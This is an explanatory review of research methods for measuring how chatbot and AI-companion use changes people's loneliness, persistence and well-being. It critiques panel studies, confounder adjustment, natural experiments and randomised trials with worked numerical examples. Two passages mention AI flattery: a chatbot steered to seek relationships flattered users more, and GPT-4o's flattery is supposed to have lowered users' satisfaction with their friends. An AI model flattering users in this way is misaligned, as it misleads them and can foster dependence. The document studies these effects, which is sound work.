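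Hedrih reports that people tended to feel less connected in the four months after a breakup, which suggests that the broad measure was responsive enough to detect the effect of a large event. Any effect of chatbots may well be smaller. The panel also provided less data on chatbot users than its size suggests. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and 26% to 30% of participants reported any social use of chatbots at a given wave. If those 979 people were typical, about 250 to 290 of them were social users at any one time.

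Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their finding that isolation came before chatbot use is more secure, since it appeared with both measures, than their finding that chatbot use came before isolation, which depends on one question.

### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to fictional characters and other chatbot personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, and how much people used them for companionship and confided in them. They report that sustained use was associated with lower well-being.

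The study's main model links use in the first survey to well-being in the second, both directly and indirectly through later use. The size of the indirect link is the product of the link from early use to later use and the link from later use to later well-being. The direct links were −0.03 or −0.04 for all three kinds of use, and none was distinguishable from zero. The indirect links were −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for the other two. All three indirect links were statistically significant when the researchers classified companionship from people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot.

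Those indirect links are very small. They also depend on a step between later use and later well-being, which the researchers measured in the same survey, so the data don't show which changed first. The model adjusts for earlier use and well-being, so this step means roughly that people whose use was higher than expected had lower well-being than expected. A man who lost his job in March, became unhappy in April and started confiding in a chatbot in May would fit this result as well as a man whose chatbot use made him unhappy.

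The study's indirect link from use to well-being could appear even if chatbots had no effect on well-being and unhappy people used them more. If early use and early well-being are unrelated, early use predicts later use with a coefficient of 0.43, each standard deviation of lower well-being at the second survey raises use at that survey by 0.10, and well-being correlates with itself at 0.6 over the year, the model gives an indirect link of about −0.03, as in the study. It also gives a direct link of about +0.03, which cancels the indirect one. Zhang and colleagues found a direct link of −0.03 for intensity, which would be some evidence against this explanation if the estimate were precise. But its p-value of 0.51 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with either direction of influence.

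A second model adds time spent with other people in person. Heavier users reported less of it, and people who reported less had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that the links between chatbot use and well-being were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". For intensity of use, though, the indirect path through in-person time was −0.02 and the remaining direct link was −0.06, so the indirect path accounted for only about a quarter of the total. The direct link was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but this doesn't show that it is zero.

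The researchers also asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so its place in the sequence is harder to establish than that of chatbot use. Some people may have been spending little time with others long before they discovered Character.AI. To support the proposed sequence, a study would need to measure chatbot use in one wave, in-person time in the next and well-being in a third, and to adjust for earlier values of each.

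The study provides better evidence on how use itself develops. People who used chatbots more intensively in the first survey used them more for companionship a year later, even after adjustment for whether companionship had been their main purpose at the start. But this cross-effect was also estimated without random intercepts, which require more than two waves. Some people may have been inclined towards companionship all along, and one question about their main purpose may not have captured this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two waves are too few to describe how use and well-being influence each other. Selective dropout is also a concern, since 63% of the original sample was missing.

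### AI use and critical thinking among medical students

A third wave lets researchers put the steps of a proposed effect in order, as Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) did in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*. They analysed surveys from 372 medical students in China at the start, middle and end of a year of hospital rotations, during which the students used an AI diagnosis system under senior doctors' supervision. Students who took a more active part in AI-assisted diagnosis later scored higher on critical thinking. The researchers attribute this partly to the students having become better at understanding and evaluating AI output.

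Three waves are also enough to include random intercepts. *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement*, another three-wave study of AI in education, included them. Yang and colleagues used the older model, and their data suggest that the choice matters. Critical thinking correlated at 0.68 between the first two waves and at 0.74 between the last two. If students' scores in each wave had depended only on their scores in the previous one, the first and third waves would correlate at about 0.68 × 0.74, or 0.50. The actual correlation was 0.61, as we would expect if some students were consistently better critical thinkers than others. Measurement error could also contribute to the gap, but it would bias the older model as well.

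The reported cross-effects are also hard to reconcile with the published correlations. For the first six months, Yang and colleagues report an effect of 0.23 for AI participation on critical thinking and 0.09 for the reverse. Recalculating these effects from their correlations, using the formula for two measures, gives about 0.11 and 0.13. Including AI literacy at the first wave, as their model does, lowers these to about 0.06 and 0.09. Their model also adjusts for age, gender and grades, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference. On the recalculated figures, critical thinking predicts later AI participation at least as well as participation predicts later critical thinking.

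The indirect effect through AI literacy has a similar problem. The paper reports it as 0.142, but the coefficients for its two steps, 0.341 and 0.289, multiply to about 0.10.

Yang and colleagues also tested the reverse order, from critical thinking through AI literacy to participation, but that model fitted the data less well. However, this comparison can't rule out stable differences between students as the explanation, because neither model included them. Able and conscientious students may have scored higher on critical thinking and volunteered for more AI-assisted cases all year. Average critical thinking rose by about 0.8 standard deviations over the year, but supervised hospital work would probably have improved it without any AI.

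### Panels that began before chatbots

All three studies began after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show what their participants were like before chatbots became common. Some national panels have earlier data. Germany's Socio-Economic Panel and Australia's HILDA survey began measuring personality in 2005, and the Dutch LISS panel in 2008. If one of these panels added good questions about how much and why people use chatbots, researchers could compare participants' current dispositions with several measurements from before 2022. An effect from someone's first year with a chatbot would then appear as a change from their earlier level, and a random intercept estimated from the earlier waves would not absorb it.

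Researchers could also use the early waves to check whether people who became heavy chatbot users were already changing beforehand, which newer panels don't allow. Suppose these users' conscientiousness fell by 0.1 standard deviations between 2023 and 2027, relative to people who never used chatbots. If it had already fallen by the same relative amount between 2017 and 2021, the later decline would probably be a continuation of the earlier one. Personality scales in national surveys tend to be short and cover broad traits, so they could still miss a decline in something as specific as Ruth's persistence.

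## Other causes that produce the same change

Suppose Ruth had answered a persistence questionnaire every year since 2015, and her score fell only in the two years after she began using a chatbot. The chatbot could have caused the drop, but so could something else that happened to her in those two years.

### How users can change without the chatbot's influence

Some people start using a chatbot because they are already changing. A man whose friends are drifting away may download a companion app in March and be lonelier by September, but he would have become lonelier without it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which people with few social contacts turn to AI companions and then see even less of others. If so, researchers who compare users with non-users would attribute to the chatbot both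 the loneliness it caused and the loneliness that led people to use it. Several measurements from before each person started using a chatbot, like those in the older national panels, would help separate the two.

A life event can also cause both the chatbot use and the change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed a user who had lost a partner and then chatted with a celebrity persona that resembled the partner. Bereavement makes people lonely and can lead them to download a companion app, so loneliness and app use can rise together even if the app has no effect. For *Large Language Lovers*, a study of relationships with chatbots, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people, six of whom spoke of past trauma, including the loss of loved ones. Happier events cause the same problem. A student who starts university may leave her friends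 behind, sleep less and begin using ChatGPT for essays, all in the same month. Researchers can ask participants at each wave which life events they have had and when, and then compare bereaved people who took up a chatbot with those who didn't.

People also change as they age. Young adults tend to become more conscientious, which could hide harm caused by a chatbot. If users' conscientiousness rises by 0.2 standard deviations over four years while that of non-users of the same age rises by 0.3, the chatbot may have slowed the users' development, but a study of users alone would show an improvement.

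Dispositions may change across the whole population in the same years, perhaps because of rising prices or a war. If a study only follows people born in one year, researchers cannot separate this change from ageing, since everyone in the study gets four years older between 2022 and 2026. With several age groups, they can compare people who were 22 in 2022 with people who were 22 in 2026. They can also use non-users to estimate how much of the change happened without chatbots, but people who still avoid chatbots in 2026 may be unusual in other ways.

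People's use of other technology can change around the time they start using a chatbot. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) tracked people's browsing in 2022 and 2023 and found that after people adopted a language model, their use of search engines eventually fell by more than 20%. Chatbot use probably caused that fall, so any harm from searching less is part of the chatbot's effect. But someone who buys a new phone may start both using a chatbot and watching two hours of short videos a night, and the videos may make her less patient. Logs of all her apps would help separate the two effects, especially if other people in the study took up only chatbots or only short videos.

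Finally, the people who remain in a study may differ from those who leave. Suppose a chatbot lowers the patience of 30 users by 10 points and doesn't affect another 70, so the true average loss is 3 points. If 20 of the harmed users and 10 of the others drop out, the average loss among those who remain is only 1.4 points. If instead 50 of the unaffected users get bored and leave, the average loss is 6 points. Studies that recruit only long-standing users have the same problem, because people who quit early never enter the sample. Researchers should keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot. They can also offer a random selection of dropouts a generous payment for a short final survey, to find out how they differ from those who stayed.

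### Why adjusting for time with friends can mislead

Adjusting for a factor means, roughly, comparing people who are alike in that respect. Adjusting for a bereavement that happened before someone started using a chatbot makes the comparison fairer, but adjusting for time with friends may make it less fair, because chatbot use can affect how much time people spend with friends. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and interacted more with others, although 84% of participants had mostly used AI for productivity.

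Suppose heavy chatbot use reduces the time people spend with friends by two hours a week, and each lost hour raises loneliness by half a point. Heavy use then raises loneliness by one point. If researchers compare only heavy and light users who spend equal time with friends, they will find no difference, because they have controlled for the lost time that made heavy users lonelier.

Adjusting for a third variable can also make chatbot use appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that half of 400 people are heavy chatbot users and, independently, half are overworked. Overworked people score 4 for patience and the others score 6, whether or not they use a chatbot heavily. Heavy and light users therefore both average 5 overall. Now suppose that people who are overworked or heavy users rarely see friends, while everyone else sees them often. Among those who rarely see friends, heavy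 users still average 5, but light users average 4 because all of them are overworked. A researcher who compared only people who rarely see friends would wrongly conclude that heavy chatbot use makes people more patient.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*. Their regression initially included all the confounders they had identified, along with mediators, which are steps on the path from cause to effect. They report that use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use was a key mediator between the two. If long sessions lead to problematic use, and problematic use leads to loneliness, chatbots make people lonelier even without a direct link. A single survey can't show whether the effects occur in that order.

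A safer rule is to adjust only for things that were fixed before people began using the AI. *CauProphet* (2026), which presents an AI agent for causal reasoning, applies this rule to data from Bastani and colleagues' school experiment. The agent estimated the effect of AI on exam scores without adjusting for practice scores, because AI had affected those too.

The rule is harder to follow over several years. Seeing friends less in spring may result from chatbot use in winter and lead to more use in summer, so it can be both a mediator and a confounder. Statisticians developed marginal structural models for this situation. These models give more weight to people whose chatbot use was unusual for someone with their history, so that in the weighted sample use no longer depends on how much people had been seeing their friends. But the weights can balance only the parts of that history that researchers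 measured.

### Outcomes that AI should not affect

A negative control is a comparison in which the chatbot should have no effect, so any difference reveals another cause. For example, a study of loneliness could ask whether a close relative has fallen seriously ill in the past year, which chatbot use can't cause. If heavy users report more illness among relatives, they are probably having harder years in general, which could also explain their loneliness.

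Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, applied this idea to 3.2 million records from a mathematics learning platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but graph problems require them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. A new curriculum or a weaker intake of students would probably have affected both kinds of problem.

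The researchers also examined a placement test that some students take under supervision. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but not in supervised ones. On a small set of randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a wide confidence interval of 2% to 44%. A 25% fall in the odds would take a student from 60% right to about 53%.

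This is good evidence that AI changed how students study, but the design would not detect a change in disposition. If AI had made students less persistent in general, they would also have given up sooner on graph problems, and the comparison would have subtracted that effect. The researchers report that time on graph problems stayed stable, which is weak evidence against a general loss of persistence.

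*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses a similar comparison to estimate how ChatGPT's release affected the way people speak. It compares words that ChatGPT overuses with words that it neither overuses nor underuses but that followed similar trends before the release. The method assumes that ChatGPT did not change how often people say the comparison words. A negative control for dispositions similarly requires a disposition that the chatbot does not affect, which is hard to find if a chatbot affects someone's whole character.

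### Comparing siblings or co-workers

Researchers can also compare people who share many of the likely causes. Siblings usually share a childhood home and about half of the genes that vary between people. Co-workers share an employer and often a workload. If a colleague of Ruth's who keeps the same firm's books has never used a chatbot but has become just as quick to give up, the workload is a more likely explanation than the chatbot.

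But the reason Ruth used the chatbot and her colleague didn't may also explain the difference in their persistence. The colleague may have refused it because she enjoys hunting for errors, in which case she would probably have stayed more persistent anyway. The chatbot may also affect the colleague indirectly, if Ruth now passes on its answers or expects her to work faster.

Like changes over time, differences within pairs are less reliable than single scores. By the same formula, if a measure of chatbot use has a reliability of 0.80 and siblings' use correlates at 0.40, the difference between siblings has a reliability of about 0.67. A real effect would then look about a third smaller than it is. Finding no difference between siblings is therefore weaker evidence against an effect than it seems.

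### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Researchers can never measure every confounder, but they can calculate how strong a missing one would have to be to explain their result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced a simple version of this sensitivity analysis, the E-value, in 2017. It is calculated from a risk ratio (RR), the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. If 30% of heavy users and 20% of light users become much lonelier over a year, the risk ratio is 1.5.

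E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.37

To explain the whole result, a hidden cause would need a risk ratio of at least 2.37 with both heavy use and loneliness, beyond everything the researchers had already adjusted for. If one of the links is weaker than that, the other has to be stronger. For links of strength a and b, the largest risk ratio that confounding alone can produce is:

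a × b / (a + b − 1)

If bereavement were three times as common among heavy users as among light users and doubled the risk of becoming much lonelier, it could produce a risk ratio of up to 6 / 4, or 1.5, enough to explain the result. But the ratio would reach 1.5 only if every heavy user had been bereaved. If 6% of heavy users and 2% of light users had been bereaved, it would be only 1.06 / 1.02, or about 1.04. A hidden cause weaker than the E-value can't explain the result alone, while a stronger one may or may not.

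Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval for the risk ratio starts at 1.1, that E-value is about 1.43, so a fairly weak hidden cause could make the data compatible with no effect. A weak hidden cause could also explain a small effect. By a common conversion, a d of 0.10 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.10 and an E-value of about 1.4. Many traits, such as living alone, could be 1.4 times as common among heavy users. The E-value doesn't account for errors from selective dropout or poor measurement.

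### Natural experiments

The strongest evidence without random assignment by researchers comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who can use a chatbot. When a regulator blocks ChatGPT, for example, people lose access regardless of events in their own lives, such as a bereavement, that could also change their dispositions. Researchers have studied several such events, but they mostly measured effects on work, grades and expressed mood. None of the studies below measured a disposition before and after the event.

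The usual analysis, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Here are invented scores for persistence around a ban in Italy.

| | Month before | Month of the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.9 | +0.1 |

The estimated effect of the ban is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2 points. It doesn't matter that Italians started higher, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban Italian scores would also have risen by 0.1. Although nobody can observe that directly, researchers can check whether scores in the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier months, and whether the same analysis finds an "effect" for a made-up ban on an earlier date.

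The method is less convincing when people choose when to start. Yuan and colleagues used it to compare Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users with those of similar people, for a year before and after each user's first post in a Replika forum. Language suggesting loneliness and suicidal thoughts rose more among Replika users than in any of the three comparison groups. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't fully account for outside shocks. If a man's partner died in March and he first posted in the forum in April, his grief could produce the same change, because most of the "before" year would precede her death and all of the "after" year would follow it.

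Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, for four working days before and after the block. They found no overall effect on output. Among less experienced users, about 23% produced something on a typical day, and the block raised this share by about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from almost zero to about 4. When they repeated the analysis with made-up ban dates, they found no similar pattern.

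*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same event. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer window is better suited to software projects, which take weeks. But the 6.4% is an average over all Italian developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of them had used it, those users' productivity would have had to fall by about 32% to produce that average. The paper also treats the use of new languages as a sign of new skills, though a developer can have ChatGPT write code in a language without learning it.

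Italy's block on ChatGPT is a poor test of lasting change. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the block began, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians quickly turned to tools to get around it.

Service outages are unexpected, but usually too short to change a disposition. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compared share trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, used outages to study learning among 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university. An outage should affect learning only by changing how much students use ChatGPT, so it can help separate the effect of use from the effect of being a weaker student. The researchers report a significant long-term decline in learning, although the courses lasted only four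 or five weeks.

Outages could still be useful for measuring persistence. Ruth's firm could log how long its staff kept working on a problem after ChatGPT went down, which would test what they do when they lose help unexpectedly. Logs from several years of outages could reveal a trend, though staff would also learn that the service usually comes back, and that could itself change how long they keep working.

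When a firm staggers a chatbot's roll-out, giving it to one office in January and another in July, the second office can serve as a control group for six months. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of such a roll-out in customer support. Staff with the AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour and were less likely to leave. The lower turnover could bias a study of dispositions, because impatient people who would otherwise have quit may stay and lower the group's average patience. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff, also measured speed and customer ratings, and leaves long-run learning and loss of skill to future research.

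Roll-outs are probably the best opportunity to study cases like Ruth's, because they affect daily work for months and employers know the dates in advance. A firm could give staff a persistence task and a questionnaire before the first office starts using the tool. But managers shouldn't choose the most eager office to go first, and the comparison between offices ends once everyone has the tool.

**Character.AI's limits on minors.** Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and then, from 25 November 2025, stopped their open-ended chats. Researchers could compare users who turned 18 three months before that date with users who were due to turn 18 three months after it. The two groups should be very similar, but the younger one regains access after three months, which leaves little time to detect a lasting change. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026)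 also notes that Character.AI enforced its age rules weakly and that young people could sign up with a false age. If 40% of the younger group kept their access, the comparison would find only about 60% of the true effect.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (*Disrupted Companionship*, 2026) compiled 30 disruptions to AI companions, including these limits, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 disruptions, from 90 days before each to 14 days after. When an average disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal expression was about 12%, but the uncertainty interval includes zero.

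These figures describe forums rather than individual people, so they can change when only posting habits do. Suppose 10 of a forum's 100 members are anxious and everyone posts once a day. If the anxious members start posting twice a day, the share of anxious posts rises from 10% to 18% without anyone becoming more anxious. Losing a companion may also be distressing in itself. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) experienced age restrictions as the loss of something that helped them cope. Distress in the first fortnight after such a loss therefore doesn't show what years of use had done to users.

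**The withdrawal of GPT-4o.** In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people used as a companion, with GPT-5. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users compare the change to losing a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the change as a natural experiment but covers only the first 48 hours. Lee, Bo and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners, and found that the tone had been getting slightly more positive before the change and grew more negative after it. They had no unaffected group for comparison, so they had to assume that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. They collected the forum's most popular and newest posts a few months after the change, so ordinary posts may be more common in the later part of their data.

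When a company withdraws a model, researchers can test the effects of that chatbot's manner better than the effects of chatbots in general, because most people can switch to the replacement. If GPT-4o's flattery had made users less satisfied with their friends, their satisfaction should have recovered in the months after the withdrawal, compared with that of people who had used another company's chatbot throughout. But some of the people Lee, Bo and colleagues studied moved their companions to other platforms, and OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, so the most attached users were probably the least likely to go without it.

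## Experiments that assign or withdraw chatbots

Random assignment rules out bereavements, ageing and most other rival causes, but what a trial can show still depends on what the comparison group does. Suppose that after a month of talking to a warm chatbot, people rate their loneliness at 5 out of 10 on average. People who talked to a businesslike chatbot and people without a chatbot also average 5, while people who texted a fellow student every day average 4. Depending on the comparison, researchers would correctly conclude that the chatbot's warmth made no difference, that having a chatbot made no difference, or that the chatbot left people a point lonelier than texting a fellow student would have.

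### One chatbot style against another

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) required 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. The current version of the paper reports no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

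The first version, from March 2025, did report small effects. After adjustment for daily time with the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed. But the voices also affected how long people chatted (4.4 minutes a day with text, 6.2 with the engaging voice), so this adjustment can mislead just as adjusting for time with friends can. People who type for six minutes a day are unusually keen, and if keen users tend to be lonelier, the voices will appear to reduce loneliness even if they have no effect on it.

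People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever condition they were assigned to. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and they averaged it over the same four weeks in which loneliness could change, so loneliness may have led to the extra use. To test the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to assign people different amounts, such as five or thirty minutes a day.

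In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 981 people and found that the assigned topic did affect whom they wanted to confide in. Before and after the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose AI to talk about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
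|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups already differed in their preference for AI before the first conversation. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large in fewer than 1 in 200 trials. The most likely reason is that the final analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Those the researchers removed included 644 people who missed daily tasks, 101 who used the chatbot too little and 29 who typed when they should have spoken.

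Removing people because of what they did after assignment can undo the randomisation, as in the first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues. If some people in the personal group skipped days because they disliked telling a chatbot about their lives, and the researchers removed them, those who remained would look keener on AI even if no conversation had changed anyone's mind. The answers about choosing a human are better evidence, because all three groups started at similar levels. The fall of 10 points in the personal group, against 1.5 in the non-personal group, is probably a real effect of the conversations. These answers are still stated preferences, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe whom people turned to.

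Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's manner much more finely. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes the model more "relationship-seeking" when added to those numbers. The model then jokes, claims feelings and experiences of its own, and shows interest in the user as a friend might. The researchers used five "doses": adding the whole vector (the warmest version), adding half, leaving the model unaltered, subtracting half, and subtracting the whole vector (the coldest).

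In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the model seemed rose linearly with the dose of steering. Steering is also more stable than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a chat, strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while instructed models shifted by about 4. This stability matters in a trial because participants could otherwise change their assigned condition by asking the model to behave differently. However, steering towards relationship-seeking also made the model flatter people more, so either change could have caused the effects.

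In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap was 4 points by the twentieth session. A moderately warm version was the most popular, and the median commercial model of 2025 was only slightly less warm.

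Some forms of attachment grew even as the chatbots became less appealing. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month in all groups, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined. By the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

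Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That percentage means little by itself, because about a quarter of participants would show this pattern if their ratings varied at random with no overall trend. The difference between randomised groups is better evidence. They estimate that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

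People who used a warm chatbot for a month had no measurably better mental health or social life than people who used a cold one. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the interval for social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10. Even a small benefit from warmth is therefore unlikely. Everyone in this trial had a chatbot, so it could not detect any benefit or harm that the warm and cold versions shared.

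To get closer to a comparison with no chatbot, the researchers ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had one session and then none for a month. People who discussed emotional topics for four weeks had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics, but about the same emotional health as people who had only one session. Emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than done harm. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so the comparison between trials is weaker than those within each trial.

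In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed their relationships over five days with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had neither. Closeness to the chatbot rose with each session by about the same amount in all three groups. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation.

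The experiment randomised only personalisation. Every participant had five sessions, so the effect of repetition was estimated by comparing responses before and after, and the different daily topics or growing familiarity with the study could have contributed to it. The memory and control groups also differed in more than memory. After the first session, when the chatbot had nothing yet to remember, the memory group was already less willing to take its advice (d = −0.35). The researchers suspect that the extra instructions they gave the personalised chatbots caused this difference.

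More worryingly, after five days, participants in the memory and control groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group felt about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so doesn't feel like a substitute for a friend. If so, we might expect the questionnaire group to have felt less close to their chatbot, but they felt as close to it as the other groups did to theirs. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the drop in comfort came from using a chatbot at all.

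### A chatbot against no chatbot or another activity

The simplest comparison group has no chatbot and only answers the surveys. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, includes a week-long experiment in which people were less lonely after each day's chat than before it. Their loneliness after chatting was also significantly lower than the control group's on four of the seven days. On the second day, it averaged 32.9, compared with 37.1 in the control group, a small difference (d = 0.14) that could have been due to chance.

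The control group's loneliness also fell, to 33.1 by the fifth day. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt caring. Without a control group, they would have credited the chatbot with that improvement. But the main comparison is between people who had just finished a conversation and people who hadn't, so it tests a temporary state rather than a lasting change. De Freitas (2026) notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the relief did not build up from session to session.

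Having a chatbot also gives people a daily routine and something to do, so researchers can give the control group another activity to isolate the chatbot's effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities are solitary, involve typing words, and reward people for coming back.

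Participants sent time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session, and could earn up to $10 extra a week for not missing a day. Both groups completed sessions on about 6.6 days a week. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which includes a sense of belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The chatbot group felt a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

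Only 155 people completed the trial, so a simple comparison of the groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a d of about 0.45. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect several times larger than those in Kirk and colleagues' confidence intervals. Guingrich and Graziano gave participants a ten-question personality questionnaire, but only on the first day. Repeating it on the last day would have taken a minute or two. They asked about sociability at both the start and the end, but it was not one of the five outcomes in their main hypotheses.

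A control activity must not itself change the disposition being measured, so the right choice depends on the disposition. Word games are a sensible control for loneliness but would be a poor one for persistence. If three weeks of crosswords taught people to keep trying, the chatbot group would look less persistent by comparison even if the chatbot had no effect.

Researchers can also compare a chatbot with another person. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) did this with first-semester university students in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Each day for two weeks, the students texted another new student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote a short journal entry. The study included 296 students (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Those who texted had to send at least one message a day and exchanged about eight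 to ten on average (Gizmodo, *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot*).

According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a peer were less lonely afterwards. Those given a friendly chatbot for two weeks did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day. With about 100 students in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a small difference (d = 0.2) between the chatbot and daily writing.

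If one group improves significantly and another doesn't, that doesn't by itself show that the two groups differ. If loneliness fell by 0.25 points with a peer and 0.15 with the chatbot, each with a standard error of 0.1, only the first drop would be significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues are suitably cautious in concluding that texting a peer "may be more effective".

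De Freitas objects that the pairs of students had met briefly in person before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If Sam forgot them overnight, it was at a disadvantage compared with someone the student had met. A fellow student may also offer real benefits that no chatbot can, such as an introduction to other people. The trial therefore can't show whether the students' conversations with each other were better than those with Sam.

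When both groups are given an activity, either activity could cause a difference between them. In two of their other experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. The researchers conclude that people become more likely to choose the kind of partner they have just talked to.

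Comparing people's choices before and after the conversation suggests that most of the gap between the groups on this measure arose because people who talked to a stranger became less keen on AI. In the human group, the share who preferred an AI fell by about 17 points, from 62.2%. In the AI group, it rose by only about 2 points, from 67.7%.

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 students chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five days and keep a journal for five days, in random order, with a weekend in between. The students' self-esteem was higher after the journal week than after the chat week. The researchers didn't measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it, chatting may have lowered it, or both.

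In a crossover design, each person serves as their own control, for example by using a chatbot one week and keeping a journal the other. This is efficient for measuring temporary effects but badly suited to lasting ones, which are what researchers studying dispositions care about. Suppose a week with a chatbot permanently lowers everyone's patience by 4 points. People who keep the journal first will score 4 points lower after the chatbot week, but people who chat first will score equally low after both weeks. If half the people start with each, the average difference between the weeks is 2 points, half the true effect.

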